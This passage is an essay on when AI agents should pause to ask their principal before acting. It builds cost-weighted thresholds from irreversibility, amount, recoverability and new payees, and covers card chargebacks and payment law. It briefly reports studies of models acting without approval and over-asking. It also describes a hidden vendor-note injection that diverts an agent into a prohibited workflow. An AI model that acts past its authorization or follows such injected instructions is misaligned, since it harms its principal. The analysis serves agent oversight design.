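# When an AI agent should stop and ask: thresholds that weigh irreversibility, amount and a new counterparty

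## The choice between acting and asking

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks for people, such as sending emails, editing files, booking travel and paying bills. People give it a goal and leave the steps to it, so it regularly has to choose whether to take an action that nobody has explicitly approved or stop and ask. If it never asks, it will eventually do something harmful that its user did not want, but if it always asks, it saves the user very little work. One way to decide is to use a cost-weighted escalation threshold, in which the agent compares the harm it can expect from going ahead with the burden of interrupting the user.

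Suppose an agent works for the owner of a small design firm. One morning it is about to do three things: buy a $200 office chair with the firm's card, send $200 in cryptocurrency to an address it has never paid before because a contractor's invoice gives that address, and delete a folder of old project files because the owner wrote "clear some space on the shared drive". The owner probably wants all three. A mistake about the chair would most likely end in a return or a dispute with the card company, but after a mistake about the address, the money would probably be gone. If deleting the folder was a mistake, rebuilding the files could take no work at all or weeks of it.

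Some terms, before going further. The *principal* is the person or organization for whom the agent acts, here the owner. *Escalation* means pausing an act to ask the principal for a decision. An *unauthorized act* is one that the principal would have refused if asked. A *counterparty* is whoever stands at the other end of an act, such as the shop or the holder of the crypto address. (The deletion has no counterparty.)

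Lawyers use "authorized" differently. The definition above depends only on the answer the principal would have given, whereas agency law starts from the instruction. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a 1958 text of the American Law Institute, under which an agent who should realize that an instruction has conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act on it. If the owner would have said yes to deleting the folder, the deletion is authorized in the sense used here, but by the legal standard the agent may still lack authority.

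Escalation here is also narrower than asking a question, because it covers only requests for permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates a request for permission (may I permanently delete this file?) from a request for a missing fact (which of these two files do you mean?). An agent can know all the relevant facts and still need permission.

### Two errors, one payer

An agent makes an error if it acts when the principal would have refused, or asks when the principal would have agreed. Pochampally measured similar errors by having ten language models judge 156 short scenarios in which an agent was about to act. Three computer-science students labeled the same scenarios. Where most of the students would have held back, the models chose to act in 20.2% to 58.8% of cases, which the study calls under-intervention. Where most of the students would have acted, the models held back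 in 19.4% to 29.0% of cases, which it calls over-intervention. The models differed far more in their rates of under-intervention.

These are small, invented scenarios, and the students agreed with one another only moderately, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in real use. Choosing "ask" also meant only that a student thought the act was worth a question, not that the user would refuse. In some of the cases counted as under-intervention, acting without asking would therefore have turned out fine.

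*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes the simplest case for language-model agents, in which the human bears an error cost if the agent acts wrongly and a labor cost if it escalates. With a card payment, the merchant or the bank may bear part of the loss. The agent itself bears neither cost, so someone has to specify both for it.

Asking always interrupts the principal, whatever the answer, but the interruption is small. Acting without asking rarely causes a loss from an unauthorized act, though that loss may be large. To compare the two, the agent needs the average loss across all the times it would act without asking.

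### The basic rule

Write p for the refusal probability, the chance that the principal would refuse this act if asked. Write D for the unrecovered loss, meaning what an unauthorized act costs after the principal has got back whatever can be got back. And write c for the interruption cost, what one question costs the principal in time, attention and delay. Then:

Acting costs p × D on average.
Asking costs c.

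So the agent should ask when p × D > c, or equivalently, when the probability p is greater than the escalation threshold p* = c / D.

These numbers for the morning's three acts are invented. Each question costs the owner $2, which is about two minutes at $60 an hour. The agent estimates a 2% chance that the owner would refuse each act.

| Act | Unrecovered loss D | Expected cost of acting, p × D | Threshold c / D | Decision |
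|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase | $20 | $0.40 | 10% | Act |
| Crypto transfer | $200 | $4.00 | 1% | Ask |
| Permanent deletion | $500 | $10.00 | 0.4% | Ask |

The agent should ask before making the crypto transfer but buy the chair without asking, even though both cost the same and the owner would approve each 98 times out of 100. The decision depends on how much of the money couldn't be recovered if the owner disapproved.

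In the deletion example, D can change greatly while the instruction stays the same. Pochampally describes an agent that can either permanently delete a generated thumbnail in a Downloads folder or move it to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. If the agent moved the firm's folder to a similar Trash, and restoring it cost $1 of somebody's time, D would be less than c, the $2 cost of asking. The threshold would then be above 100%, so no amount of doubt would justify asking.

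Giving all three acts the same 2% is unrealistic, because p should be higher when the agent has never paid the address before. In practice, most of the difficulty is in working out how much higher, and how D depends on the amount and the chance of recovery.

### Where the rule comes from

The inequality is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern recognition systems, which assign each input to a class and sometimes get it wrong. Chow let the system "reject" an input and give no answer, and derived the best rule for when to do so. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) restates his rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from the best guess exceeds the loss from abstaining. Chow treated every wrong answer as equally bad, with a loss of 1. If the loss is D instead,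 his rule becomes the one above.

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that abstaining should carry a larger penalty than a correct answer and a smaller one than an error. With two classes and a penalty of 1 for an error, the penalty for abstaining should be less than 0.5, because guessing by coin flip already averages 0.5.

Unlike Chow's recognizer, the software in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) could consult its user. His example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar, ask whether the user wanted it opened, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each option two utilities, one for when the user wanted to schedule something and one for when the user did not,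 and LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility. This rule produces two probability thresholds. The software acts above the higher one, does nothing below the lower one, and asks when the probability falls between them.

His contribution was to treat a question as an action with its own costs and benefits, alongside doing nothing. The basic rule is the boundary between asking and acting in his scheme. The other boundary is easy to recover. Let V be what the principal loses if the agent silently drops an act that the principal wanted. Doing nothing then costs (1 − p) × V on average, and asking is the best of the three options only when

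c / D < p < 1 − c / V.

If the chair is worth $30 to the owner over not having it, the agent should drop the purchase without a word only if it puts the chance of refusal above 93%. Agents carrying out an instruction rarely have that much doubt, so the lower-cost comparison is nearly always between acting and asking. (Set V equal to D, and the range disappears once c reaches half of D, which is the coin-flip limit on Chow's rule again.)

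Horvitz also let users set the thresholds directly, and pointed out that a threshold implies a set of utilities even if nobody has written them down. The same is true of spending limits. A principal who says "ask me about anything over $100", puts the cost of an interruption at $2 and expects to recover nothing from an unauthorized payment is acting as if 2% of payments were unauthorized.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general method for decisions in which different mistakes have different costs, which is to estimate the probability of each possibility and choose the option with the lowest expected cost. This can mean acting on the less likely possibility, as when a bank declines a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate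 one, because that annoys a customer. Approval earns 2% of the amount if the transaction is legitimate and loses all of it if not. These figures imply that the bank should refuse a $200 transaction once the probability of fraud passes about 9.8%, and a $2,000 one once it passes about 2.9%. The threshold falls as the amount rises, so a single threshold for all payments would be wrong for most of them.

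Elkan also warns that costs should all be measured from the same baseline. A widely used dataset of German loan applicants assigns a cost of 0 to turning down a bad customer and 1 to turning down a good one. The bank's cash flow is the same in both cases, because it has lent nothing, so the two figures must come from different baselines. A designer of escalation rules can make the same mistake by charging the loss D to acting and also crediting asking with avoiding it. This counts D twice and makes the agent ask too often.

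### What the rule takes for granted

Comparing p × D with c gives the correct choice if the principal answers correctly, the agent knows p, a single scale can measure both losses and interruptions, and each act is independent of the others. These conditions are all idealizations, and some distort the comparison more than others.

Asking keeps the total cost to c only if the answer prevents the loss. An owner who approves the crypto transfer without reading the address is interrupted and still loses the $200. Even an attentive principal needs a question that a yes or no can settle. Pochampally sent the same reply, in effect "yes, go ahead", to 227 questions that models had raised while working with tools. Of these, 120 were simple requests for permission, and the models went ahead in 97.5% of them. The other 107 were questions that a yes does not settle, such as when to do something or which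 of two options to take. When the question was about timing, the reply left the time unspecified, and the models went ahead only a third of the time.

The least realistic assumption is that the agent knows p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of image classification, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain errors. For agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of any consistent bias in the estimates. Overconfident agents act too often, and underconfident ones ask too often.

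The rule doesn't require an exact p, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where a system can go ahead if it can establish that its answer is more than 80% likely to be right, and it doesn't need to estimate whether the figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the agent with the crypto transfer only has to establish whether p is above or below 1%. Even that is hard, because 200 similar payments would be expected to produce four refusals at a rate of 2% and one at a rate of 0.5%, and few agents will have that many payments to learn from.

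A lost folder of photographs and an interrupted train of thought are awkward to measure on one scale. Franc and colleagues discuss this difficulty for classifiers and describe two alternatives: fix the share of cases that the system must decide by itself, or fix the risk it may run on those it does decide. They prove that both lead back to a threshold on expected loss. So a principal who cannot say how much an interruption matters could allow, say, five questions a day, and the agent would use them where p × D is largest. It would still have to rank a lost folder against a lost payment. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends either fixing the weights between different kinds of loss in advance or reporting each kind separately. It also bars an agent from acting on the outside world while authorization is unknown, so those cases need no comparison.

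Horvitz's approach also assumes that each act stands alone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) object in *When Should Users Check?* that agents now carry out long tasks in which one early mistake can spoil every later step. In such a task, D has to include the work that the principal must redo. Questions also affect one another. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies agents that can ask only a fixed number of questions per session. Under that limit, a question asked now uses up one that the agent could have asked later, so the agent has to count more than the two minutes against asking.

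Harmless acts can also add up to a forbidden one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions hidden in a vendor's note divert the agent partway through. The damaging step passes every check, even though the workflow as a whole sends the auditor information the user had prohibited. A principal who saw only that step would probably approve it.

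Payments can go wrong this way without any attacker. Suppose the $200 crypto transfer is split into ten transfers of $20 to the same new address. Each has an expected loss of $0.40, well under the $2 cost of a question, so an agent that applies the rule to one transfer at a time will send all ten. But all ten depend on whether the same address is right, so the expected loss on the whole series is still $4, and a single $2 question before the first transfer would have resolved the doubt.

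## One threshold from amount, recoverability and a new counterparty

The design firm's agent can't look up D, the unrecovered loss. It can usually find the amount on an invoice, though, and form some idea of the odds of a refund, and D follows from those:

D = (1 − r)M + h

The amount at stake, M, is the value that the act moves, spends or destroys. The recovery fraction, r, is the share of M that the principal can expect back if the act proves unauthorized. The recovery effort, h, is the time and money needed to get that share back. For the $200 chair, suppose r is 0.9 and h is $10, about ten minutes of the owner's time. If the owner never wanted the chair, the firm gets back $180 on average, loses the other $20 and spends $10 worth of time on the return or dispute, so D is $30.

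r has to describe the purchases that the owner would have refused, which may be quite unlike the average purchase. The owner recovers nearly all the money from mistaken purchases at honest shops, but little from payments to fake ones. If the owner recovers 95% from honest shops and 20% from fake ones, an r of 0.9 means that one in fifteen of these purchases went to a fake shop.

The formula also overstates D for very small amounts. On an $8 purchase it gives $10.80, but an owner would write off the $8 rather than dispute it, so D should never exceed M.

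Deleting data transfers no money, so M is what it would cost to recreate the data or do without it, and r depends mostly on whether a backup exists.

### Allowing for a careless yes

The basic rule assumes that a principal who is asked always stops an unauthorized act. Let q be the catch rate, the chance that the principal notices and stops it. "Would have refused" now has to mean "would have refused after reading the question properly", since otherwise nobody could approve an unauthorized act by mistake. The expected loss from acting is still pD. The expected loss from asking is now c + p(1 − q)D, because p(1 − q) is the probability that the act is unauthorized and the principal approves it anyway.

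Asking is cheaper when qpD > c, so the escalation threshold is

p* = c / (qD).

If q is 1, the threshold is c / D, as in the basic rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the unique best threshold for an agent whose probability estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted event happens. They state it in terms of the chance of being right, so their agent escalates when that chance is below 1 − c / D.

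All the inputs below are illustrative. A question still costs $2, and the owner catches nine unauthorized acts in ten.

| Act | M | r | h | D | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment | $200 | 0.9 | $10 | $30 | 7.4% |
| Crypto transfer | $200 | 0 | $0 | $200 | 1.1% |
| Deletion with a tested backup | $5,000 | 0.99 | $50 | $100 | 2.2% |
| Deletion without a backup | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 | 0.04% |

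On these numbers, deleting $5,000 worth of backed-up data calls for less caution than sending $200 in crypto. This comparison depends heavily on the backup, which sometimes fails. If r were 0.95 instead of 0.99, D would triple to $300 and the threshold would drop to 0.74%.

As in Elkan's bank example, no single cutoff on p could serve all four acts. *Proactive Service Agents* states more generally that a fixed cutoff on probability is guaranteed to be optimal only if the value of stepping in changes in only one direction as that probability rises, and if the act's other features stay fixed or the agent averages over them correctly.

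A cutoff that sounds strict can also imply that an error costs little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a medical agent should escalate when its chance of success falls below 0.9, and an agent that summarizes content when it falls below 0.5. If the helper is always right, a cutoff of 0.9 is correct only if a medical error costs ten times as much as a question, or $20 when a question costs $2.

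The quantity qpD is a simple case of the value of information, which is how much the agent can expect an answer to improve its decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has language models use the general version. For each possible answer, the model estimates how good its best action would then be. It averages these values over the answers, subtracts the value of acting now, and asks only if the difference exceeds the penalty for asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was a fixed confidence threshold, which had to be retuned for each task and each penalty.

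When an agent asks for permission, a yes lets it do what it would have done anyway, so asking is valuable only because the answer might be no. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a benchmark around the same idea. A solver computes how much worse the agent's plan could turn out if a fact stayed hidden. The benchmark also includes control facts that make no difference to the plan, and asking about those is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is about them.

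### What the helper does with the question

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a threshold that looks similar but can have a very different value. It applies to a small language model that can hand over to a stronger one partway through an answer. Once the small model has nothing left to compute, it should hand over if its chance of being wrong exceeds (1 − q) + c / D, where q is the chance that the stronger model gets the answer right. With the crypto transfer's numbers, this threshold is 11%, ten times the 1.1% in the table.

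The gap arises because the stronger model takes over the whole problem, while the owner only approves or rejects the agent's proposal. The stronger model can fail where the small one would have succeeded, so its 10% error rate applies to every handover. A careless approval by the owner does harm only when the act was unauthorized. So Shaikh's version would suit an agent that passes the invoice to a colleague to handle from scratch, and c / (qD) suits one that asks for permission.

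A catch rate of 0.9 is probably generous. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Those who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They probably approved some of the others because they were happy with them. For example, 30 of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. If they were happy with the call, it wasn't unauthorized in the sense used here, so the group's true q may be higher than 59.6%.

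A much lower figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the AI company's coding agent. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request partway through each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, but the result is still far below 90%.

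A lower q raises the threshold. For the $200 crypto transfer, p* is 1.7% at Yan's rate and 7.4% at Anthropic's, so an agent that put the chance of refusal at 4% would ask at Yan's rate and send the money at Anthropic's. The transfer is equally risky in both cases, but at Anthropic's rate acting costs $8 on average and asking costs $8.91, because the owner pays $2 for a question that rarely stops a transfer. The sensible response would be a clearer question or a different kind of check, but the formula leaves out both options because it compares only acting with asking.

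### A payee with no record

A first-time counterparty is one with whom the agent has no approved history for this principal. To estimate p for such a payee, the agent needs a starting guess and a way to revise it. A Beta distribution provides both. Beta(a, b) works like a record of a refusals and b approvals, and its average is a / (a + b). Starting from Beta(1, 24), the agent treats a new payee as if the owner had already answered 25 requests and refused one, which makes p 4%. Each further approval adds one to b. After n approvals and no refusals,

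p = 1 / (25 + n).

Systems that learn what people like commonly use the same method. The recommender in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (2024), for example, keeps a Beta distribution for each item and updates it from the user's replies.

With this prior, the agent makes the card payment without asking, because 4% is below the 7.4% threshold. It asks before making the crypto transfer, because 4% is above 1.1%. The exact threshold for that transfer is 1/90, so asking and acting cost the same at n = 65 approvals, and acting becomes cheaper at n = 66. For a $2,000 transfer to the same address, the threshold is 1/900, and acting becomes cheaper only at n = 876.

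The same 4% also converts into spending limits. On a first payment to a payee, the agent should ask before spending more than about $456 by card or about $56 in crypto.

Many small approvals therefore give an agent little reason to make a large transfer without asking. After 66 approved transfers of $200, the agent may send the next $200 without asking. But if the next invoice is for $2,000, asking would still save almost $20 on average and cost only $2. Even this estimate gives the small approvals too much weight, because it assumes that the owner is no more likely to refuse $2,000 than $200. An owner who barely glances at small invoices may have firm views on large ones, and a thief could deliberately build up a record of small payments first.

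A refusal changes p much more than an approval does. If the owner turns down the first request, p rises from 4% to 2/26, or 7.7%, which is just high enough that the agent should also ask before the next $200 card payment to that payee.

### Where the 4% might come from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends setting the prior from success rates on similar past tasks. For the design firm, that would be the share of first payments to new payees that the owner has turned down.

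For comparison, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent reject 3% of individual permission requests. These requests are mostly for routine commands on a computer, and few resemble a payment to a stranger, so the similarity to 4% offers little reassurance. The rejection rate also depends heavily on the kind of request, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

Refusal records also understate p, because owners can refuse only what they notice. The recorded rate is q × p. If users caught nine in ten of the commands they would have refused, the 3% refusal rate would imply a p of 3.3%, but if they caught only 13.6%, it would imply 22%. The 22% isn't an estimate for real users, because the 13.6% catch rate comes from different people and from commands chosen to be dangerous. It does show how misleading a low refusal rate can be when nobody knows how carefully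 people read.

Approvals have the same weakness. An owner with a q of 0.9 sometimes approves a payment by mistake, so each yes is slightly weaker evidence than the formula 1 / (25 + n) assumes. Allowing for this raises the number of approvals required from 66 to about 73. The recommender had a similar problem with replies that only probably applied to an item, and one version of it updates on that probability instead of on a plain yes or no.

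### Counting newness once

A new counterparty makes an unauthorized act more likely, and the 4% already reflects that. It may also make the money harder to recover. Suppose that, among new shops, one in three refused purchases went to a fake shop, rather than one in fifteen. With the recovery rates above, r falls from 0.9 to 0.7, D rises to $70 and the threshold for the chair drops to 3.2%. That is below 4%, so the agent should now ask.

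That adjustment is legitimate, because the odds of a refund are separate from the odds of a refusal. Lowering the threshold again just because the payee is new is a mistake. Suppose a designer leaves r at 0.9 but halves the threshold for all first-time payees as a precaution. The chair's threshold drops from 7.4% to 3.7%, and the agent asks. Halving the threshold has the same effect as doubling p to 8%, so the agent acts as if it had twice as much doubt as it does.

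To avoid this, the designer should be able to name the fact behind each adjustment. Some facts about a new counterparty are reasons to ask less often. For example, an owner may need four minutes instead of two to look into an unfamiliar shop, which raises c to $4 and doubles the chair's threshold to 14.8%.

Designers who want more caution than the formula gives should add it somewhere visible, such as in a higher prior, where the owner's later answers can correct it. A multiplier on the threshold doesn't change, however many payments the owner approves.

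### One answer for several payments

The card payment goes ahead when the agent looks at it alone. But suppose that it's the first of five equal payments to the same new shop, and that if the shop is the wrong one, nobody will notice until all five have gone through. An unauthorized first payment then leads to a loss of 5 × $30 = $150. The threshold for the first payment falls to

2 / (0.9 × 150) = 1.5%

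and at 4% the agent should ask.

One answer can now save more, as with the ten small crypto transfers. Newness isn't penalized again, since p is still 4% and r is still 0.9. If a single dispute could cover all five payments, the owner would spend the $10 of effort only once and the threshold would be about 2.0%, so the agent should still ask. Two payments are enough to change the decision, because the threshold is then 3.7%, which is below p.

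The agent should also ask at the start of the series, not partway through. With p at 4%, never asking costs $6 on average over the five payments. Asking before the first costs $2.60, which is $2 for the question plus an expected loss of $0.60 from the small chance that the owner misses the mistake. Asking before the second costs $3.68, because the first payment goes out unchecked.

Dong and colleagues' method looks only one step ahead, comparing acting now with acting after one more question. If it scored only the current payment, it would leave out the other four. In *Proactive Service Agents*, the value of a question includes the value of all the decisions that follow the answer. The framework also keeps a separate record of permissions, which only a verified consent or revocation can change. A yes to the first payment may leave the agent confident that it has the right shop without giving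 it permission to make the other four payments, so a good question would mention all five.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much time, rather than money, people save by catching an agent's mistakes early. They had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks and repair the agents' errors. When the agents paused for confirmation at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, participants finished 13.54% faster, and 39 of the 48 preferred this.

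A single answer can also replace most of the 66 approvals. The Beta formula treats the risk in each payment as separate, which is reasonable for a duplicate invoice or a wrong amount, but a wrong address affects every payment sent to it. Suppose the 4% for the crypto transfer consists of a 3% chance that the address is wrong and a 1% chance that something is wrong with the particular payment. After one yes, the chance that the address is wrong drops to about 0.3%, and p to about 1.3%, slightly above the threshold of 1.1%. After a second yes, p is just over 1.0%, provided the owner checks the address afresh each time, and the agent can stop asking about $200 transfers. It must still ask about the $2,000 transfer, because the 1% risk in each payment is far above that transfer's threshold of 0.11%.

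People may not want to give answers that settle anything, though. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules before the simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but once the time spent setting the rules was included, there was no reliable saving. The group also blocked less of the agent's overreach than the people who ruled on every action, by about 20 percentage points. Most of the overreach that went through did so because a participant approved it when the agent asked, and very little of it ran under an "allow" rule. (Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one.)

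An agent that counts on one answer to cover five payments will therefore sometimes have to ask five times. If the owner insists on seeing each payment, the first answer saves only $30, and the threshold for the first payment goes back to 7.4%.

### If the prior is wrong

Nobody has measured the 4% share of refusals, so the table shows what happens when it's doubled or halved. Everything else stays the same, including the prior's weight of 25 imaginary answers.

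| Act | Threshold | p starts at 2% | p starts at 4% | p starts at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 card payment | 7.4% | Act | Act | Ask until 3 approvals |
| First of five card payments | 1.5% | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| $200 crypto transfer | 1.1% | Ask until 21 approvals | Ask until 66 | Ask until 156 |
| $2,000 crypto transfer | 0.11% | Ask until 426 approvals | Ask until 876 | Ask until 1,776 |

The first decision changes only for the single card payment, which was already close to its threshold, but how long the agent keeps asking changes a lot. Deletions have no counterparty, so the agent's doubt must come from something else, such as a vague instruction. A deletion with a tested backup would go ahead at 2% doubt and need a question at 4%, while one without a backup would need a question at any of these levels.

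The weight of the prior matters too. Beta(0.2, 4.8) also starts at 4%, but it counts as only five imaginary answers, so real answers move it faster. With that prior, the $200 crypto transfer needs 14 approvals instead of 66, and the $2,000 transfer needs 176 instead of 876. Specifying only that new payees are refused about 4% of the time therefore leaves most of the agent's later behavior undecided.

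More labeled data improves the estimate, but slowly. In Shaikh's model, the bound on the extra loss from using estimated probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of labeled examples, so halving it takes four times as many. Shaikh also argues that better calibration helps more than a better decision rule. The table supports this, since the number of questions about the same $200 transfer varies from 21 to 156 even though every column uses the same formula.

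### When waiting is worth something

Losing $5,000 irreversibly may be worse than the figure suggests, because it also removes the chance to decide later with better information. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. They found that it can be best to delay an irreversible decision if more information may arrive, even when waiting has drawbacks. A planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often.

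In the design firm example, again with invented numbers, the old project folder has no backup and would cost $5,000 to rebuild, and there's a 1% chance that the client will reopen the project. Deleting the folder today would save $60 in storage fees, and deleting it next week would save $55. The expected loss is $50, so on averages alone, deleting today comes out ahead by $10.

But the client will announce its decision within the week. If the agent waits, 99 times out of 100 it deletes the folder a little late and saves $55, and the other time it keeps the folder. Waiting is worth $54.45 on average. Without the client's news, waiting a week and then deleting would be worth only $5. The other $49.45 is the option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open while information is on its way. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that option value is distinct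 from the closely related value of information, though one bounds the other.

The agent's estimate is 1% today. Next week it will be either 0% or 100%, but the average is still 1%, so the agent has no reason to expect bad news. The gain comes from being able to act differently depending on what it learns, as Shaikh points out about a model that can gather more evidence before handing over.

The term qpD already counts the value of information that the owner could give right now, so adding option value for it, as a further premium for irreversibility, would be another case of double counting. Option value comes from information that neither the agent nor the owner has yet. It still matters when deciding whether to ask, because the owner may know that the client is about to decide, while the agent may not. "Not until we hear from the client" is a refusal for the time being, so p has to include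 the chance of that answer. The loss from ignoring that answer is $44.45, the difference between waiting and deleting today.

The argument for waiting doesn't apply if no relevant news is coming or if the news couldn't change the decision. It is weaker if waiting also closes off choices, as when a discount expires tonight. Otherwise, deleting a folder is close to an ideal case for the argument, because the choice is all or nothing. For choices of degree, such as how much money to send, economists have disagreed about how often the effect holds. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it holds widely there too. They attribute the exceptions to unusually shaped benefit functions and to people who care more about steady consumption from one period to the next than about the total.

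### Losses the principal can't afford

The formula treats a $5,000 loss as 25 times as bad as a $200 loss. That's roughly right for a principal who could absorb either loss, but it understates the harm to one whom the larger loss would ruin. People who would give up some money on average to avoid a large loss are risk averse.

A common way to model this is to measure harm by the change in the logarithm of the principal's wealth, so that losing half of it is the same harm at any level of wealth. Suppose the owner has $6,000. The threshold for the $200 crypto transfer falls only slightly, from 1.11% to 1.09%. The threshold for the $5,000 deletion without a backup falls by more than half, from 0.044% to 0.021%, because the deletion would leave the owner with the equivalent of $1,000. In practice, the agent would ask about that deletion in either case unless it were almost certain of the answer.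 The adjustment matters more for cases like a payment to a long-standing supplier, where p could be very small and the amount could be most of what the firm has.

Risk aversion and option value are separate reasons for caution, and an agent can count both when both apply. Neither Arrow and Fisher's result nor Henry's depends on risk aversion. Narain and colleagues simulated a savings problem in which they could vary risk aversion on its own, and found that high risk aversion wasn't what made the irreversibility effect fail.

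The two reasons also apply to different principals. Risk aversion depends on how large the loss is compared with what the principal has, and it applies even if nobody will learn anything new. A firm with $6 million in the bank would again have a threshold of 0.044% for the deletion, but it would have just as much reason to wait for the client's decision.

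## What a chargeback does and does not undo

The calculation that let the agent buy the $200 chair without asking was based on the owner getting back 90% of the money from an unwanted card purchase. That figure depends in large part on chargebacks, in which the bank that issued the card takes a payment back from the merchant. Chargebacks protect well against stolen cards and shops that never send the goods. They help much less when the agent bought the wrong thing, so 90% may be too high for the agent's own mistakes.

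### From approval to final credit

When the agent pays, the shop's bank sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuer, the bank behind the card. The issuer approves or declines it within seconds. The card industry calls this approval "authorization", which is a third meaning of the word. The approval commits the issuer to pay, although the issuer does not know whether the owner wanted a chair.

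If an American consumer then objects to the charge, the dispute usually goes like this:

1. The cardholder tells the issuer. For credit cards, Regulation Z (the federal rule on consumer credit) allows 60 days from the first statement that shows the charge.
2. The cardholder gets temporary relief. A credit card holder can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates, for up to two billing cycles and at most 90 days. For debit cards, Regulation E (the federal rule on electronic transfers) gives the bank 10 business days. If it needs longer, it generally has to credit the account provisionally, and it can then take up to 90 days over a card purchase.
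3. The issuer takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop, usually with a fee.
4. The shop accepts the loss or replies with evidence, such as the order and proof of delivery. If the two banks still disagree, the network can decide.
5. The issuer makes the credit permanent or reverses it.

An agent that checked the account after the second step and recorded $200 as recovered would overestimate r, the share of the money that comes back, because the shop hasn't replied yet. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, but r can't be calculated from that number because it depends on how many disputes the cardholders won and how many unwanted purchases nobody disputed.

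A successful chargeback returns the buyer's money but shifts the loss to the shop, which loses the sale, the fee and sometimes the chair. Shops with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their payment processor, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). D excludes the shop's losses because it counts only the principal's.

### When the agent had permission to pay

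A consumer needs grounds for a chargeback, and an agent's misunderstanding may not qualify. An article on the legal news site Mondaq gives a hypothetical example of a consumer who asks an AI assistant for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The purchase is unauthorized in the sense used here, because the consumer would have refused it. Whether it is legally unauthorized depends partly on how the agent paid.

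Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority comes from how the principal's conduct looks to outsiders, and a person who gives an agent a working card makes the agent look entitled to use it. Goodwin concludes that a payment is arguably authorized even if the agent went beyond its instructions.

The consumer can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. This clearly covers a chair that never arrives. It applies poorly to a chair that arrives as described, although a consumer who refuses the delivery has a better argument than one who keeps the chair. Goodwin expects some people who just dislike the agent's choice to claim that they didn't accept the goods or that the shop didn't deliver them as agreed. A designer shouldn't set r by assuming these disputes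 will succeed, because the agent would then be relying on its principal to make a misleading claim.

The design firm also lacks these dispute rights, because they cover consumer credit and the firm has a business card. Regulation Z's limit on liability for unauthorized use does cover business cards, but in other disputes the firm relies on the card network's rules and its own contract with the issuer.

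Regulation E gives consumers less protection. It covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts, including debit card payments, but its definition of an unauthorized transfer generally excludes one made by somebody to whom the consumer gave the means of access. The consumer can end this exclusion by telling the bank that the person no longer has permission, but only for later transfers. FBT Gibbons' *The payment infrastructure layer*, another law firm's analysis, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. The consumer authorized the agent's access, so the bank may owe nothing under Regulation E. A consumer who paid by debit card would then have to rely on the card network's dispute rules and the shop's return policy.

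Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted in nearly the same form, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honor the order even if it was unauthorized. An agent using the firm's real credentials would normally pass that procedure. Once the receiving bank has accepted the payment, the firm mostly depends on the payee to return it, or on a lawsuit. (A hold before the money leaves, such as the one India has proposed, would give the firm another chance.)

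For the agent's own mistakes, r depends more on the seller than on the payment method. In these invented examples, each payment is $200, a question costs $2, and the owner catches 90% of unauthorized acts when asked. Recovering a payment takes $10 of effort, except for the ticket, which the owner writes off.

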